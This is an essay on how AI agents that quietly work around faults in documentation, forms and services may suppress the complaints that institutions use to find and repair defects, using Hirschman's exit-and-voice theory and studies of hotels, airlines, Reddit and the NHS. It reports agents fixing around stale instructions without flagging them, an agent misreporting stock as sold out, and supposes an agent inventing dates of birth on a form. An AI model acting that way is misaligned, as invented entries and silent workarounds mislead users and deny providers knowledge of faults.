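# How AI agents that work around faults can silence the complaints institutions rely on

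## How institutions learn that something is broken, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. People use agents to write software, fill in forms and deal with customer service, and the agents run into faults such as dead links, outdated instructions and forms that reject valid answers. An agent that works around a fault spares its user the trouble, but the people responsible for the fault may not hear about it. Companies, software projects and public offices have long learned about many of their defects from people who got stuck and then complained, asked for help or took their business elsewhere. In 2026 some researchers and practitioners in software argued that agents could reduce this feedback, so that products and documents get worse without the people in charge noticing.

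### One wrong line, met by a person and by an agent

In late 2016, the official manual for version 9.5 of PostgreSQL, a free database system, had a mistake in an example of `to_timestamp`, a function that turns text into a time. The example read a text beginning "15:12:02" with a pattern beginning `HH`. `HH` stands for an hour on the twelve-hour clock, which has no hour 15, so anyone who copied the example got an error. The error comes with a hint to use the 24-hour clock, so an experienced user gets past it in a minute, but a beginner who trusts the manual more than the error message could lose an hour.

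On 29 December 2016 a reader, michaelrush (2016), reported the mistake in *Error in to_timestamp() example*, pasting in the error message and writing that `HH` needed to be `HH24`. The website forwarded the comment to a public mailing list, and Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's developers, replied about six hours later. The correction changed one line. Lane explained in *Fix incorrect example of to_timestamp() usage* that the development version already had the right pattern, but Lane had not thought of carrying the fix back to older releases. The developers already knew about the mistake, but they had overlooked the people still reading the old manuals until one of those readers reported it.

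The same channel still worked ten years later. PostgreSQL's manual pages have a "Submit correction" form for reporting anything that is incorrect, unclear or at odds with the reader's experience. On 26 June 2026, a reader used it to send a vague request to check whether the condition in an example query was right (*Check query*, 2026, in PostgreSQL's mailing-list archive). The condition was wrong, and the developer Masao Fujii traced the error to a very old edit that had changed it by accident. The request also led Gustafsson, a fellow developer, to check the rest of that edit for similar slips. Gustafsson found none (*Re: Check query*, 2026), and Fujii (2026) published the correction on 8 July, twelve days after the reader's question.

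A coding agent that copied the `to_timestamp` example would get the same error and the same hint. It would most likely change `HH` to `HH24`, run the code again and continue its task. The user would receive working code, and the manual would stay as it was.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) records one such encounter call by call. It took place in the code repository of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. Coding agents working there load an instruction file at the start of every session, and one line of it gives the command for running a group of tests. On 14 July 2026 pyflow's developers moved those tests to a new folder. They later edited the instruction file twice without correcting the command. The researchers planted a small bug in the code and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix it. The agent did so with a search, a read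 and an edit, then checked its fix with the documented command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed. No tests ran, but the computer reported success because the agent had passed the output through a second command to trim it, and that command had worked. The agent needed two more attempts to verify its fix, whereas one attempt was enough when the line had been corrected. By the end the agent had fixed the bug and the tests passed, but the wrong command was still in the file for the next session to load.

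### The terms

The `HH` in the manual and the old folder name in pyflow's file are faults. A fault is a defect in a product, document, rule or service that its provider could repair. Friction is the time and effort a person spends, and the annoyance they feel, because of a fault or a procedure. A fault does not always cause friction. One report collected in *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) is about a data-storage tool whose documentation wrongly described a folder as safe to remove. A reader who removed it could permanently lose data but would feel no friction while doing so.

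A signal is anything that alerts a provider to a fault, such as a complaint, a question, a bug report or even a lost customer. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice". A workaround gets the task done but leaves the fault in place, as when a programmer types `HH24` in their own code and moves on. A repair removes the fault for everyone who would otherwise encounter it later, as Lane's one-line edit did for readers of the older manual.

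People worked around faults long before agents existed, mostly without telling anyone. The error in the 2026 example query was very old, and presumably many readers had passed over it. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out one advantage of agents. When an agent works around a fault, the workaround can show up in its trace, the stored record of what it read, tried and did, whereas a programmer who works around an outdated reference may leave no record.

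Some signals also come from machines. An ordinary program that depends on another company's service expects answers in a fixed format. If the service renames a field, the program breaks, and its owners get an alert and soon contact the provider. An agent reads the answer as text and interprets it as best it can. The blog post *the tool version bump your agent quietly adapted to* (tianpan.co, 2026) sums up the difference as "Brittleness is the signal." In its illustrative scenario, a search service renames the status "in stock", and an agent that no longer sees the old wording tells customers for weeks that goods are sold out. Unlike in the pyflow case, the agent failed at its task. It hid the fault behind a wrong answer, and the harm came to light later as a rise in "out of stock" replies. A successful workaround doesn't produce even this late warning, because the user has no reason to complain.

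### Loops that correct and loops that run away

The theory behind the worry comes from the study of systems, where a feedback loop is a chain of effects that leads back to its starting point. In a balancing loop, a problem produces a response that reduces it, as when a room cools and a thermostat turns on the heating. In a reinforcing loop, each change makes the next one larger, as in an epidemic, where infected people infect others. The chapter *Why Systems Surprise Us* in Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* describes balancing loops as holding a system near an equilibrium and reinforcing loops as generating exponential growth.

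*Who Tells the Documentation Team?* (Bhat and Guo, 2026) applies this to the documentation that programmers rely on and describes two balancing loops. In the direct loop, as in the PostgreSQL story, a developer finds the documentation wrong or incomplete and reports it through a channel that the responsible organisation runs, such as an issue tracker (a public list of reported problems) or a proposed correction. In the indirect loop, developers ask questions on mailing lists or on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, and some write blog posts or record videos to make up for what the official pages lack. A documentation team that watches these places can see where its readers get stuck, even though no one has sent it a complaint.

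Bhat and Guo draw on Aghajani and colleagues, who sorted 824 documentation-related discussions by hand, to show where different problems turn up. Of the 485 discussions about what the documentation contained, 88% came from issue trackers and proposed code changes and fewer than 1% from Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow led only for questions about documentation software, with 61% of 134. These figures partly reflect how the researchers searched, so they may understate how often errors in documentation come up on Stack Overflow. The researchers included Stack Overflow threads only if they had a documentation-related tag. A programmer confused by a bad manual page would normally tag the question with the product's name, and the search would have missed it.

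Bhat and Guo argue that agents weaken both balancing loops. Developers who get their answers from an agent stop reading the documentation and posting questions, and they no longer write the posts and tutorials that would have shown what was missing. As a result, they never submit the reports and votes that would have reached the documentation team. Bhat and Guo then describe two reinforcing loops that could take over once the balancing loops fail.

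In one of them, an agent reads an ambiguous page and writes faulty code from it. If a company later trains a new model on that code, the model learns the error, and the next generation of agents repeats it.

The other loop is organisational, and it carries over most easily to institutions outside software. Agents work around faults that people used to complain about, so the documentation team receives fewer complaints. To a manager, the drop looks like evidence that the documentation is good enough, which seems to justify spending less on maintaining it. The documentation gets worse, but the agents keep working around its faults, so complaints stay low and the documentation still looks good enough at next year's budget meeting.

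A team could easily fall into this, because many have little else to look at. In a 2025 survey by GitBook, which sells documentation software, 39% of respondents said they did not measure how well their documentation worked. Among the rest, the most common measure was written feedback from users, at 38%, followed by page views, at 35%.

Bhat and Guo's two-page paper makes an argument and reports no measurements of its own. The studies it cites are about what programmers do. In 2023, for instance, Shraddha Barke and colleagues found that users of the coding assistant Copilot often accepted its suggestions without consulting any documentation. Such findings support the first step in the argument, that people read and ask less, but they do not show that any documentation team received fewer useful reports or that any manager cut a budget for that reason.

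### Who stands between the person and the institution

What happens to a lost signal depends on whom the AI agent works for. An intermediary is a person, firm or AI agent that deals with an institution on someone else's behalf, and an AI intermediary can occupy any of three positions.

An agent can work on the user's side, as pyflow's coding agent did. The provider then sees at most an anonymous visit, and often nothing. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and counted 3,033 times an agent dealt with documentation of any kind, about 3% of all recorded events. Three fifths of those involved instruction files written for agents or the agents' own working notes. Classical technical documentation made up 10.6%, and API reference pages 1.3%, or around 40 in all. A team that counts page views as well as complaints could therefore see both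 fall. The user has a record of what went wrong but, with the task finished, little reason to read it.

A support chatbot works for the institution. The person with the problem still makes contact, and the conversation is stored on the provider's computers, so the provider has a record of the problem even if nobody reads it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a working system of agents for maintaining documentation, argues that where the documentation is exhaustive, a provider's agent is more likely to answer correctly than one the customer runs, because the provider can restrict it to approved sources. The paper treats as the hardest case documentation that no longer matches the running service without anyone having noticed. The chatbot will then pass on the mistake, and a customer who believes the answer has no reason to complain until later.

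Finally, the intermediary can stand between the two, as a search engine does when it answers a question itself or a coding platform does when it fetches documentation for thousands of programmers. In these cases a third company holds the best evidence. Bhat and Guo note that assistants like Copilot already observe which pages agents retrieve and whether developers accept the resulting code. If developers keep rejecting code based on a page, the page is probably bad. The platform's owner can see that pattern, but the page's writers cannot unless the owner shares it.

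### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, and widened from software manuals to institutions in general, the argument runs as follows.

1. Institutions depend on complaints and similar signals to discover many of their faults.
2. Workarounds suppress those signals, because a person who has got the task done has less reason to complain.
3. AI agents work around the faults they meet and do not report them to anyone who could make a repair.
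4. Complaints and questions have in fact fallen as people have taken up AI.
5. Nothing has replaced the lost signals.
6. Therefore faults remain and pile up, and quality declines without the institution seeing it.

The conclusion also assumes that new faults keep arriving, which the list leaves out. If nobody edits a correct page, it stays correct until the thing it describes changes. Software seldom stays the same. Pyflow's command was right until the developers moved a folder, and 190 of the 485 content problems in the sample that Aghajani and colleagues sorted were out-of-date documentation. Statutes and tax forms change more slowly, so the decline there would be slower.

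The fourth premise is the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret, because the number of complaints can fall for several reasons. Agents may keep complaints from reaching the institution, the product may have improved, or agents may be answering questions that never pointed to a fault, from people who hadn't found the right page. A fall in complaints therefore supports the argument only together with evidence about what the missing messages would have contained.

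An undetected fault matters even when agents get past it, because people without agents still run into it and the agents take extra steps to get around it. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare the stale line to a debt that a one-line edit would clear. The interest is the extra steps taken in every session that reaches the line until it is corrected.

The harm from losing reports depends heavily on how many people meet a fault, since one good report can be enough to get it repaired. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one person in 200 who meets a fault reports it, each independently of the others. If *n* people meet it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which is 87% for 400 people. If nine in ten of them instead send agents that never report anything, 40 people are left and the chance drops to 18%. For a fault that 10,000 people would have met, the same change leaves 1,000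 people, and the chance of a report stays above 99%. If these premises hold, the busiest pages and most common forms should go on getting corrected much as before. Faults would last in little-used material, such as the manual for an old release or the form for an unusual case, where reports used to come only from a single persistent reader.

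## Exit, voice and the silent workaround

Reporting a fault takes time, so people usually need a reason to do it. The best-known account of their reasons is Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines when customers, members and citizens leave a declining shop, club or country and when they speak up. A user whose agent works around a fault does neither, and may hardly notice the decline.

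### How managers find out about a decline

Hirschman believed that every organisation slips at times, and that many could recover if their managers noticed soon enough. Economists mostly assumed that if a firm let its quality fall, its customers would go to competitors and a better firm would take its place. Hirschman thought this wasteful when the failing firm could still recover, and wanted to know what would prompt it to do so.

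Exit and voice can both prompt management to respond to problems. When people exit, revenue or membership falls, which pushes management to look for the cause. People use voice when they complain to management, to someone with power over it or to anyone who will listen. A shareholder who dislikes how a company is run can sell the shares or speak up at the annual meeting.

Exit helps only in moderation, since a firm that loses every customer at the first drop in quality goes bankrupt before it can improve. Hirschman therefore thought a firm did best with a mix of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving quickly, while the inert ones keep paying and give it time to recover. Hirschman (1974), in a later essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, extended the point to voice. Too much of either can break an organisation apart, but it needs a minimum of both to get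 any feedback on its performance.

Voice usually demands more of a person than exit, but it gives the provider more information. Hirschman contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". The essay's example is day care for small children, which many parents wanted before anyone knew how to provide it well. When a family leaves, a nursery learns at most that something is wrong, but a parent who explains the problem gives the staff something to work on. Exit may not reveal even that much if several suppliers are equally bad, because unhappy customers circulate among them and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) found that changes of rules or moderators were associated with complaints but hardly at all with departures.

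### Why the most demanding customers can leave first

The book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria in the 1960s, where competition from trucks had not forced the badly performing state railway to improve. The trucks were taking even peanuts, a bulky cargo that travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports. Hirschman concluded that the trucks had relieved the pressure on the railway's managers. The shippers who suffered most from the poor service, and who would otherwise have pushed hardest for reform, moved to the roads. The railway lost their revenue, but its managers could count on the national treasury to make up the difference.

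Hirschman also described a "lazy monopolist", which prefers a quiet life to the highest possible profit and is glad to see its most demanding customers leave. The US Post Office was one example. People who could afford to telephone or send a telegram had less reason to fight for a faster letter service, and everyone else had to put up with the slow one. Electricity companies in developing countries were another, because customers who could not tolerate the blackouts moved away or bought their own generators. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) applies Hirschman's ideas to online communities and describes how a large platform may even gain from a departure. When a user leaves one of its communities in disgust, the company can add that fact to the profile it keeps for advertisers.

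The most demanding customers can be the first to leave when quality drops, because the drop hurts them more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that two parents have children at the same school. One values the place at £10 a week more than it costs, and the other at £100 more. A fee rise of £15 a week would drive out only the first parent. If the fee stays the same but the teaching gets worse, the first parent might count the loss as £5 a week and the second as £80. The place is then worth £5 more than it costs to the first parent and £20 more to the second. If a more expensive private school would be worth £30 more than it costs to the second parent, that parent moves and the first one stays. Hirschman used public and private schools to make this argument, but added that demanding customers leave first only if they can get something better at a higher price. If every alternative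 is worse, they stay and press for improvement.

The 1974 essay reports some evidence that people speak up more when they cannot easily leave. In 1966 the political scientists Orbell and Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, about neighbourhood problems. Black residents were more likely to turn to political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for Black residents to move. In rural Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote and labour militancy were high in provinces with little emigration and low in those with a lot. That pattern could have another cause. J. S. MacDonald, who documented it, traced both emigration and militancy to differences in how people held and farmed the land.

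By loyalty, Hirschman meant an attachment that makes people slower to leave than their interests alone would suggest. While they stay, they may try to change things. Loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice", in a phrase that Frey and Schneider quote. The option of leaving is still useful to those who stay, because a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who might go. Hirschman thought that having this option made people less willing to complain but more effective when they did.

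### Staying, saying nothing and giving up

People can also stay, say nothing and stop trying. *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction* (Farrell, 1983) added this response to Hirschman's scheme and called it neglect. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) describes the four responses at work. Exit includes quitting, asking for a transfer and looking for another job. Voice includes talking to a supervisor, suggesting a solution, going to a union and whistle-blowing. Neglect includes putting in less effort, turning up late and making more mistakes. Loyalty means waiting quietly, hoping things will improve. This makes it a response of its own, whereas Hirschman treated it mainly as a reason to put off leaving.

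Rusbult and colleagues ran three studies on what leads people to each response. In one, 128 students read about an employee whose supervisor had started giving arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. The researchers varied how good the job had been before and how long the employee had held it, among other things. The other two studies were a survey of employees and a laboratory experiment in which a job got worse. Across the three, people leaned towards voice and loyalty when they had been satisfied before the trouble began and had put a lot into the job, such as years of service. Rusbult and Lowery found the same in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, which used a 1979 survey of US federal employees.

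Good alternatives elsewhere made people more inclined to leave, but also more inclined to speak up. On the Nigerian railways, by contrast, the alternative reduced protest. Bargaining power probably explains the difference. An employee with another job offer can use it to press for changes, because most employers would rather not lose good staff, whereas the railway's managers did not much mind losing shippers. A workaround gives its user relief but no bargaining power, because the provider keeps the customer whether or not it fixes the fault.

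### Where a workaround belongs

Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect are all responses to dissatisfaction. Someone whose agent works around a broken form stays with the provider, says nothing and has little left to be dissatisfied about. In Hirschman's terms, an alert customer has become an inert one. When shippers left the Nigerian railway, the loss at least showed up in its accounts, but a user with an agent keeps paying, so the provider's accounts show no loss.

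The closest precedent in the book is the household that buys a generator. If it also keeps its connection, it goes on paying the electricity company, but the blackouts stop mattering to it. A generator is expensive and deals with only one fault, whereas an agent can deal with many for the price of one subscription.

| Response | Does the person stay? | Does the provider hear about the fault? | Does the person still feel the friction? |
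|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | No | Only that a customer has gone | No |
| Voice | Yes | Yes | Until there is a repair |
| Loyalty, as waiting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neglect | Yes, with less effort | No, though the work suffers | Yes |
| Resignation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workaround by an agent | Yes | No, unless the agent or user reports it | Hardly |

Real cases are harder to sort than the table suggests. Suppose a club's membership website rejects names with an apostrophe. The club has promised a new website by spring, so the treasurer waits, and meanwhile has an agent enter "O'Brien" as "OBrien". This is both loyalty and a workaround, and the difference becomes visible only if spring passes without a new website. Because the agent does the retyping, the delay doesn't inconvenience the treasurer, who may never ask what happened to the new website, as someone still retyping names by hand would.

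A workaround can look like neglect in the records. Suppose a clerk registers people for a public service on a form that requires a date of birth. Some applicants don't know theirs, so the clerk enters 1 January 1900 to get them registered. A careless clerk would have left their applications in a tray, but an auditor who saw all the false dates might well suspect careless work. Closer supervision would be the wrong response, because the form needs a box for "unknown". An AI agent told to complete the form might well invent a date too, and could do so for far more applicants than one clerk could handle.

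From outside, resignation is the hardest response to tell apart from a silent workaround. Someone who has claimed housing support for years might lose an hour every month to a form that doesn't save their answers. They complained at first but gave up when nothing changed. Then they get an agent, and the form takes a minute. The housing office had already stopped hearing complaints from them, so it sees no change. Before the agent, however, a survey or a new complaints office could still have drawn out the grievance in detail. Hirschman observed that apparent apathy often hides a strong interest, combined with the hope that someone else will act. After a year with the agent, the claimant may not know whether the form still loses answers.

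A workaround also differs from a repair that someone makes without telling anyone. Rusbult and colleagues count acting alone to solve a problem as a kind of voice. Levine, a scholar of citizenship, objects that Hirschman's emphasis on voice leaves out work as a way of improving things. Correcting a shared manual is work of that kind, but correcting only a private copy helps nobody else. Open-source software allows a case in between. Frey and Schneider describe how users with the right skills can copy an entire program and change the copy. If they fix a fault there, the fix is a repair for everyone who switches to the new version but a workaround for everyone else.

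### When a complaint is worth the trouble

A simple calculation shows how an agent changes a person's reasons for complaining. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it counts only the person's own time. A user expects to meet a fault *n* more times and needs *w* minutes to get past it each time. A complaint takes *c* minutes and has a probability *p* of bringing about a prompt repair. On average, complaining then saves the user *p* × *n* × *w* minutes, so it pays when

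*p* × *n* × *w* > *c*.

Suppose the user expects to run into the fault 50 more times and lose ten minutes each time, and a complaint has a one in ten chance of working. The expected saving is 0.1 × 50 × 10 = 50 minutes, so even a complaint that takes 20 minutes is worth making. If an agent handles the fault instead, each encounter takes only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, of the user's attention. The expected saving drops to one minute, so even a two-minute complaint is no longer worth making. But if the agent can also draft and send the complaint, so that it takes the user half a minute, complaining is worthwhile again.

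Whether a complaint is still worth making therefore depends on how much the agent reduces the time lost to the fault compared with the time needed to complain. In this example, the agent cuts the time lost by a factor of 50, so the expected saving from complaining falls from 50 minutes to one. Complaining originally took 20 minutes and must now take less than one, a reduction of more than a factor of 20. This is less than the 50-fold reduction in time lost because the original complaint was expected to save much more time than it took. If a complaint was only just worth making, the time it takes has to fall about as far as the time lost to the fault.

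Half a minute is also a demanding target. The user can meet it only if the agent detects the fault, mentions it, identifies where to send a report and has the text ready for approval. If the agent doesn't mention the fault, the user has to discover it before complaining, and that alone could take longer than a minute.

Easy complaints also have to work. Frey and Schneider distinguish "effective voice", such as a vote, which produces a binding result by a known process, from "affective voice", such as a debate, which expresses feelings and tries to persuade. They point out that putting pressure on a company once took a letter-writing campaign or a boycott, while today a single post naming the company may be enough. Most of these newer channels offer only affective voice, so *c* has fallen but *p* has not necessarily risen. For someone with an agent, a small change in *p* can determine whether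 complaining is worthwhile. If the chance of a repair drops from one in ten to one in twenty, a complaint that takes half a minute saves only half a minute on average and is no longer worth making.

An agent can silence only people who would otherwise have complained. Someone who expects to meet the same fault just ten more times would save ten minutes on average by complaining, so the 20-minute complaint wouldn't be worth making even without an agent. Most people who find a fault in a form they fill in once a year may therefore never have complained to the provider, even before they had agents.

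### A repair for everyone, at one person's expense

This calculation counts only the time the user saves, but a repair helps everyone who meets the same fault. If 1,000 people meet it on the same terms, a complaint that saves its author 50 minutes on average saves the group 50,000 minutes, or more than 800 hours. Once they all have agents, the same complaint saves its author one minute and the group 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The group would still save far more than the two minutes it takes to complain, but no one has a selfish reason to do it, because the person complaining would save only one of those minutes.

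A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. People are tempted to free ride on public goods, leaving the effort to others. Hirschman applied this idea to campaigning for public policies, and it also applies to fault reports. Suppose 20 other people have complained, each with an independent one in ten chance of getting the repair. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a further complaint makes a difference only about 1.2% of the time. For a user without an agent, the expected saving from complaining drops from 50 minutes to about six, so the 20-minute complaint is no longer worthwhile.

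As other people fall silent, each remaining complaint matters more, which gives a user without an agent a better reason to complain and partly offsets the loss of complaints. But that user would need to know that the others have stopped, and most people assume that someone has already reported an obvious fault. A user with an agent has little reason to complain even if nobody else does, because the expected saving is never more than one minute.

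The company that runs the agents could have a stronger reason to report the fault than any of its users. If its agents meet the fault 100,000 times and lose 0.2 minutes each time, a report with a one in ten chance of getting it fixed saves 2,000 minutes on average. The company would care much more about those minutes if it paid for the agents' extra steps itself than if it charged its customers for them.

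### Complaints that come from anger or duty

People also complain for reasons other than saving time. Hirschman came to think that the 1970 book had been too timid about voice because it treated speaking up as a burden. The wave of protest in the United States after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University changed Hirschman's mind. For many of those who took part, protesting was fulfilling in itself. The calculation can include this as another term, *b*, for whatever a person gets out of complaining regardless of the result. A person then complains when *p* × *n* × *w* + *b* > *c*, and if *b* is large enough they will complain even about a fault that takes none of their time.

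Hirschman expected this to happen mostly where the public interest is at stake. People who dislike the taste of a food stop buying it, but if they think it is a health hazard, they speak out. Shareholders had long followed the "Wall Street rule" that anyone unhappy with a company's management should sell. But around 1970, when the problem was pollution or racial discrimination, several American universities kept their shares and pressed the companies to change.

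An agent affects anger and duty differently. The anger behind many complaints comes from the friction itself, so an agent that saves someone a wasted afternoon also removes most of their urge to write a furious letter. People can report a fault out of duty without having suffered from it, but they have to know about it. A programmer who notices that the data-storage tool's documentation wrongly calls a folder safe to remove may report the error to protect strangers, even if it caused the programmer no trouble. An agent that recognises the danger and quietly leaves the folder alone takes away that opportunity, which it could preserve by mentioning the error in one line of its closing message.

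But duty and anger are unreliable. Hirschman noted that people's interest in public causes is much less stable than their preference for apples over pears. Dull faults in obscure forms are unlikely to arouse that interest often.

### Who falls silent first

Heavy users have the most reason both to complain about a fault and to get an agent. Suppose 100 people use a form without agents. Ten of them expect to meet its fault 50 more times each, and the other 90 expect to meet it only five more times each. With the earlier figures, the heavy users each expect to save 50 minutes by complaining, so they do, while the others expect to save five minutes and keep quiet. If only the ten heavy users get agents, and the agents don't make complaining easier, the number of people complaining falls from ten to zero. The other 90 still lose ten minutes at every encounter, or 4,500 minutes in all. If all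 100 people had been equally likely to complain, silencing ten of them would have removed only about a tenth of the complaints.

This is close to what Hirschman feared for public schools, except that nobody has left. The school at least loses pupils, and perhaps funding, but the office that handles the form receives as many applications as before and no complaints.

People without agents might take over some of the complaining. They still have to use the form, and the survey in Columbus suggests that people who cannot easily leave speak up more. In this example, though, each of them encounters the fault too rarely for a 20-minute complaint to be worthwhile. Their complaints may also be less likely to get the office's attention if the people who can afford good agents tend to be the most confident and best connected.

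The heavy users' agents could also bring back the complaints. If the agents cut the time a complaint takes to half a minute, all ten heavy users would again have a reason to report the fault, and a repair would help the other 90 users as well.

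## Whether complaints make institutions better

A complaint helps other people only if the provider acts on it. It can tell the provider that a fault exists, diagnose the fault and perhaps suggest a fix, and apply pressure by making the fault harder to ignore. The reader who told PostgreSQL's developers that `HH` needed to be `HH24` gave them a diagnosis but put almost no pressure on them, while a passenger who tells an airline "never again" applies pressure without explaining what went wrong. When complaints stop, an institution loses only the information and pressure it could not have got in some other way.

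### Hotels that read their reviews

Hotel guests post their complaints alongside a rating, and managers can reply publicly, so researchers can observe both the complaints and the replies. In *I Hear You*, Ananthakrishnan, Proserpio and Sharma (2023) studied US hotels on the review sites Tripadvisor and Expedia. They could not observe which managers read their reviews, so they treated public replies as a sign that managers did. They then compared the change in ratings at hotels that replied with the change at hotels that did not. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a good location, which raise a hotel's ratings both before and after it starts replying.

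Ratings rose more at the hotels that paid attention, and low-rated hotels, which had more to fix, gained the most. The hotels improved on the issues that guests had often raised. Politeness alone would not explain this, so these hotels probably used the reviews to find out what to fix. An earlier version of *I Hear You* also found that hotels with more canned replies, whose managers had probably read the reviews less carefully, improved less.

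The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Proserpio and Zervas (2017), in *Online Reputation Management*, found that replying to reviews raised a hotel's ratings by 0.12 stars and its number of reviews by 12%. But the increase in ratings is a poor measure of repairs. Proserpio (2015) explains that hotels regularly replied on Tripadvisor and almost never on Expedia, so each hotel's Expedia ratings served as the baseline for its Tripadvisor ratings. Replacing a noisy air conditioner would improve ratings on both sites, so most of the gain would cancel out. The difference more likely came from a change in who wrote Tripadvisor reviews or how they wrote them. Hotels also tended to start replying after their ratings had dropped, and some would have recovered anyway.

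Replies also affect how many people complain. *Channels of Impact* compared the same hotels immediately before and after they began replying to reviews, and found that guests then posted more reviews, especially negative ones. If people speak up more when they see someone listening, an institution that ignores complaints will receive fewer of them.

### Complaints as pressure

Large US airlines must report the scheduled and actual times of every domestic flight to the Department of Transportation, along with the causes of longer delays. They already know which flights were late, so a passenger's complaint about a delay mainly puts pressure on them.

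For *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) collected about 3.9 million Twitter posts to or about the seven largest US airlines from August 2012 to July 2014. They could match a post to the airline's performance that day in the user's home city if the user's profile named one. They measured performance by counting flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled.

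Passengers did complain more on bad days. When an airline's delays and cancellations in a city rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual day-to-day variation, posts rose by 0.078 standard deviations. The analysis compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so bad weather that affected them all equally could not explain the result. The effect was about 85% larger where the airline ran 30% to 50% of the city's flights than where it ran less than 15%, and more than twice as large where it ran over half of the city's flights.

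Gans and colleagues explain the pattern as an unwritten bargain, in which a passenger complains instead of leaving and the airline offers a concession to keep them. Let *C* be what complaining costs the passenger and *B* what the concession is worth. Let *m* be the profit the airline expects from that passenger in each later period, after allowing for future concessions. Finally, let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the value the airline puts on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. The bargain holds if

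*C* ≤ *B* ≤ *m* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

The concession has to make up for the passenger's trouble without costing the airline more than the passenger's future business is worth. For example, if *m* is $20 and *δ* is 0.8, that business is worth $80. A passenger who values the trouble of complaining at $30 can then get a $40 concession, and both sides are better off. If competition cuts *m* to $5, the business is worth only $20, and the airline would not offer enough to make the complaint worthwhile. A complete monopoly can also prevent the bargain, because a passenger who leaves in anger has to come back.

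A concession does not necessarily fix the problem that prompted the complaint. A voucher compensates one passenger but does nothing for the people on tomorrow's flight. Gans and colleagues allow that the concession could be better service, but the response they measured was a public reply. Airlines replied to 21.4% of posts, and were more likely to reply to people from cities where they ran a large share of the flights and to people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme. It remained unclear whether the complaints made any flight more punctual, and Miller (2016), discussing the study, asked whether voice helps to discipline firms at all.

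Smith and Hill come closer to measuring what an institution did. They studied 316 communities on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators set each community's rules. All had been through a public conflict involving their moderators. They divided the months from September 2020 to May 2022 into periods averaging 37 days. They measured voice by the number of negative posts about moderators, and exit by the share of regular members who stopped posting for at least three weeks.

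In a typical community with 0.10 negative posts a day, the chance that a rule or a moderator changed during the period was 22%. With 1.23 negative posts a day, it was 38%. Departures made hardly any difference. The chance was 32% when no regular members left and 33% when 2.2% did.

Smith and Hill compared each community with itself at other times, so the result can't be explained by some communities always being more quarrelsome than others. Cause and effect are still hard to separate, because an unpopular new rule can provoke complaints, and a serious quarrel can produce both complaints and resignations. Complaints were also associated with changes in the following period, which makes it less likely that the changes always came first. But a change need not be an improvement, since a new rule against criticising the moderators would also count as a change.

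### The people who never complain

Most people who experience a fault don't complain about it. Healthwatch (2025), which represents patients in England, polled people in late 2024 and found that 24% had experienced poor care from the National Health Service (NHS) in the past year. Of those, 56% did nothing and 9% made a formal complaint. Among the people who didn't complain, 34% believed the NHS would not use their complaint to improve services.

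The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how common poor care is. According to Healthwatch's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025), the NHS received 256,777 written complaints in 2024–25, 24% more than ten years earlier. Yet Healthwatch England, writing in HSJ, reported that the share of dissatisfied patients who complained formally had fallen from 39% in 2014 to 9%. If these figures were accurate and comparable, the number of people receiving poor care would have grown more than fivefold in a decade. That is hard to believe, and the two polls behind the percentages may not have measured the same thing. Even so, the complaint totals alone cannot show how much care had worsened.

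American customers seem much readier to complain. Fox Business, in *As customer problems hit a record high, more people seek ‘revenge’*, reported a survey in which 79% had complained to the company about their most serious problem, up from 72% in 2020. The survey's wording probably explains part of the gap, since people are more likely to pursue their worst problem of the year than an ordinary one. The question also leaves out the minor faults that agents work around most easily.

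The people who complain also differ from those who don't. If one district produces more complaints than another, its residents may have been treated worse or may be more willing to complain. To separate the two explanations, Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used law-enforcement cases that identified victims whether or not they had complained. Raval compared these victims with the people who complained and found much lower complaint rates in areas where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities.

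*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared complaints with actual conditions in New York. It combined 9.6 million reports to the city's 311 service, which takes complaints about things like potholes and rats, with about a million inspection ratings, leaving out inspections that a complaint had probably prompted. When a model was trained only on residents' reports, the correlation between its predictions and inspectors' ratings was only 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding earlier inspections raised it to 0.53. Worse conditions led to more reports, but where conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more. A city that sent its repair crews wherever complaints were most common would therefore favour those neighbourhoods.

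### Estimating what nobody reported

Inspections are expensive, and a street with no reports may have healthy trees or residents who don't report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to tell the difference from the reports alone. It uses 223,416 requests from the public to New York's parks department about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020.

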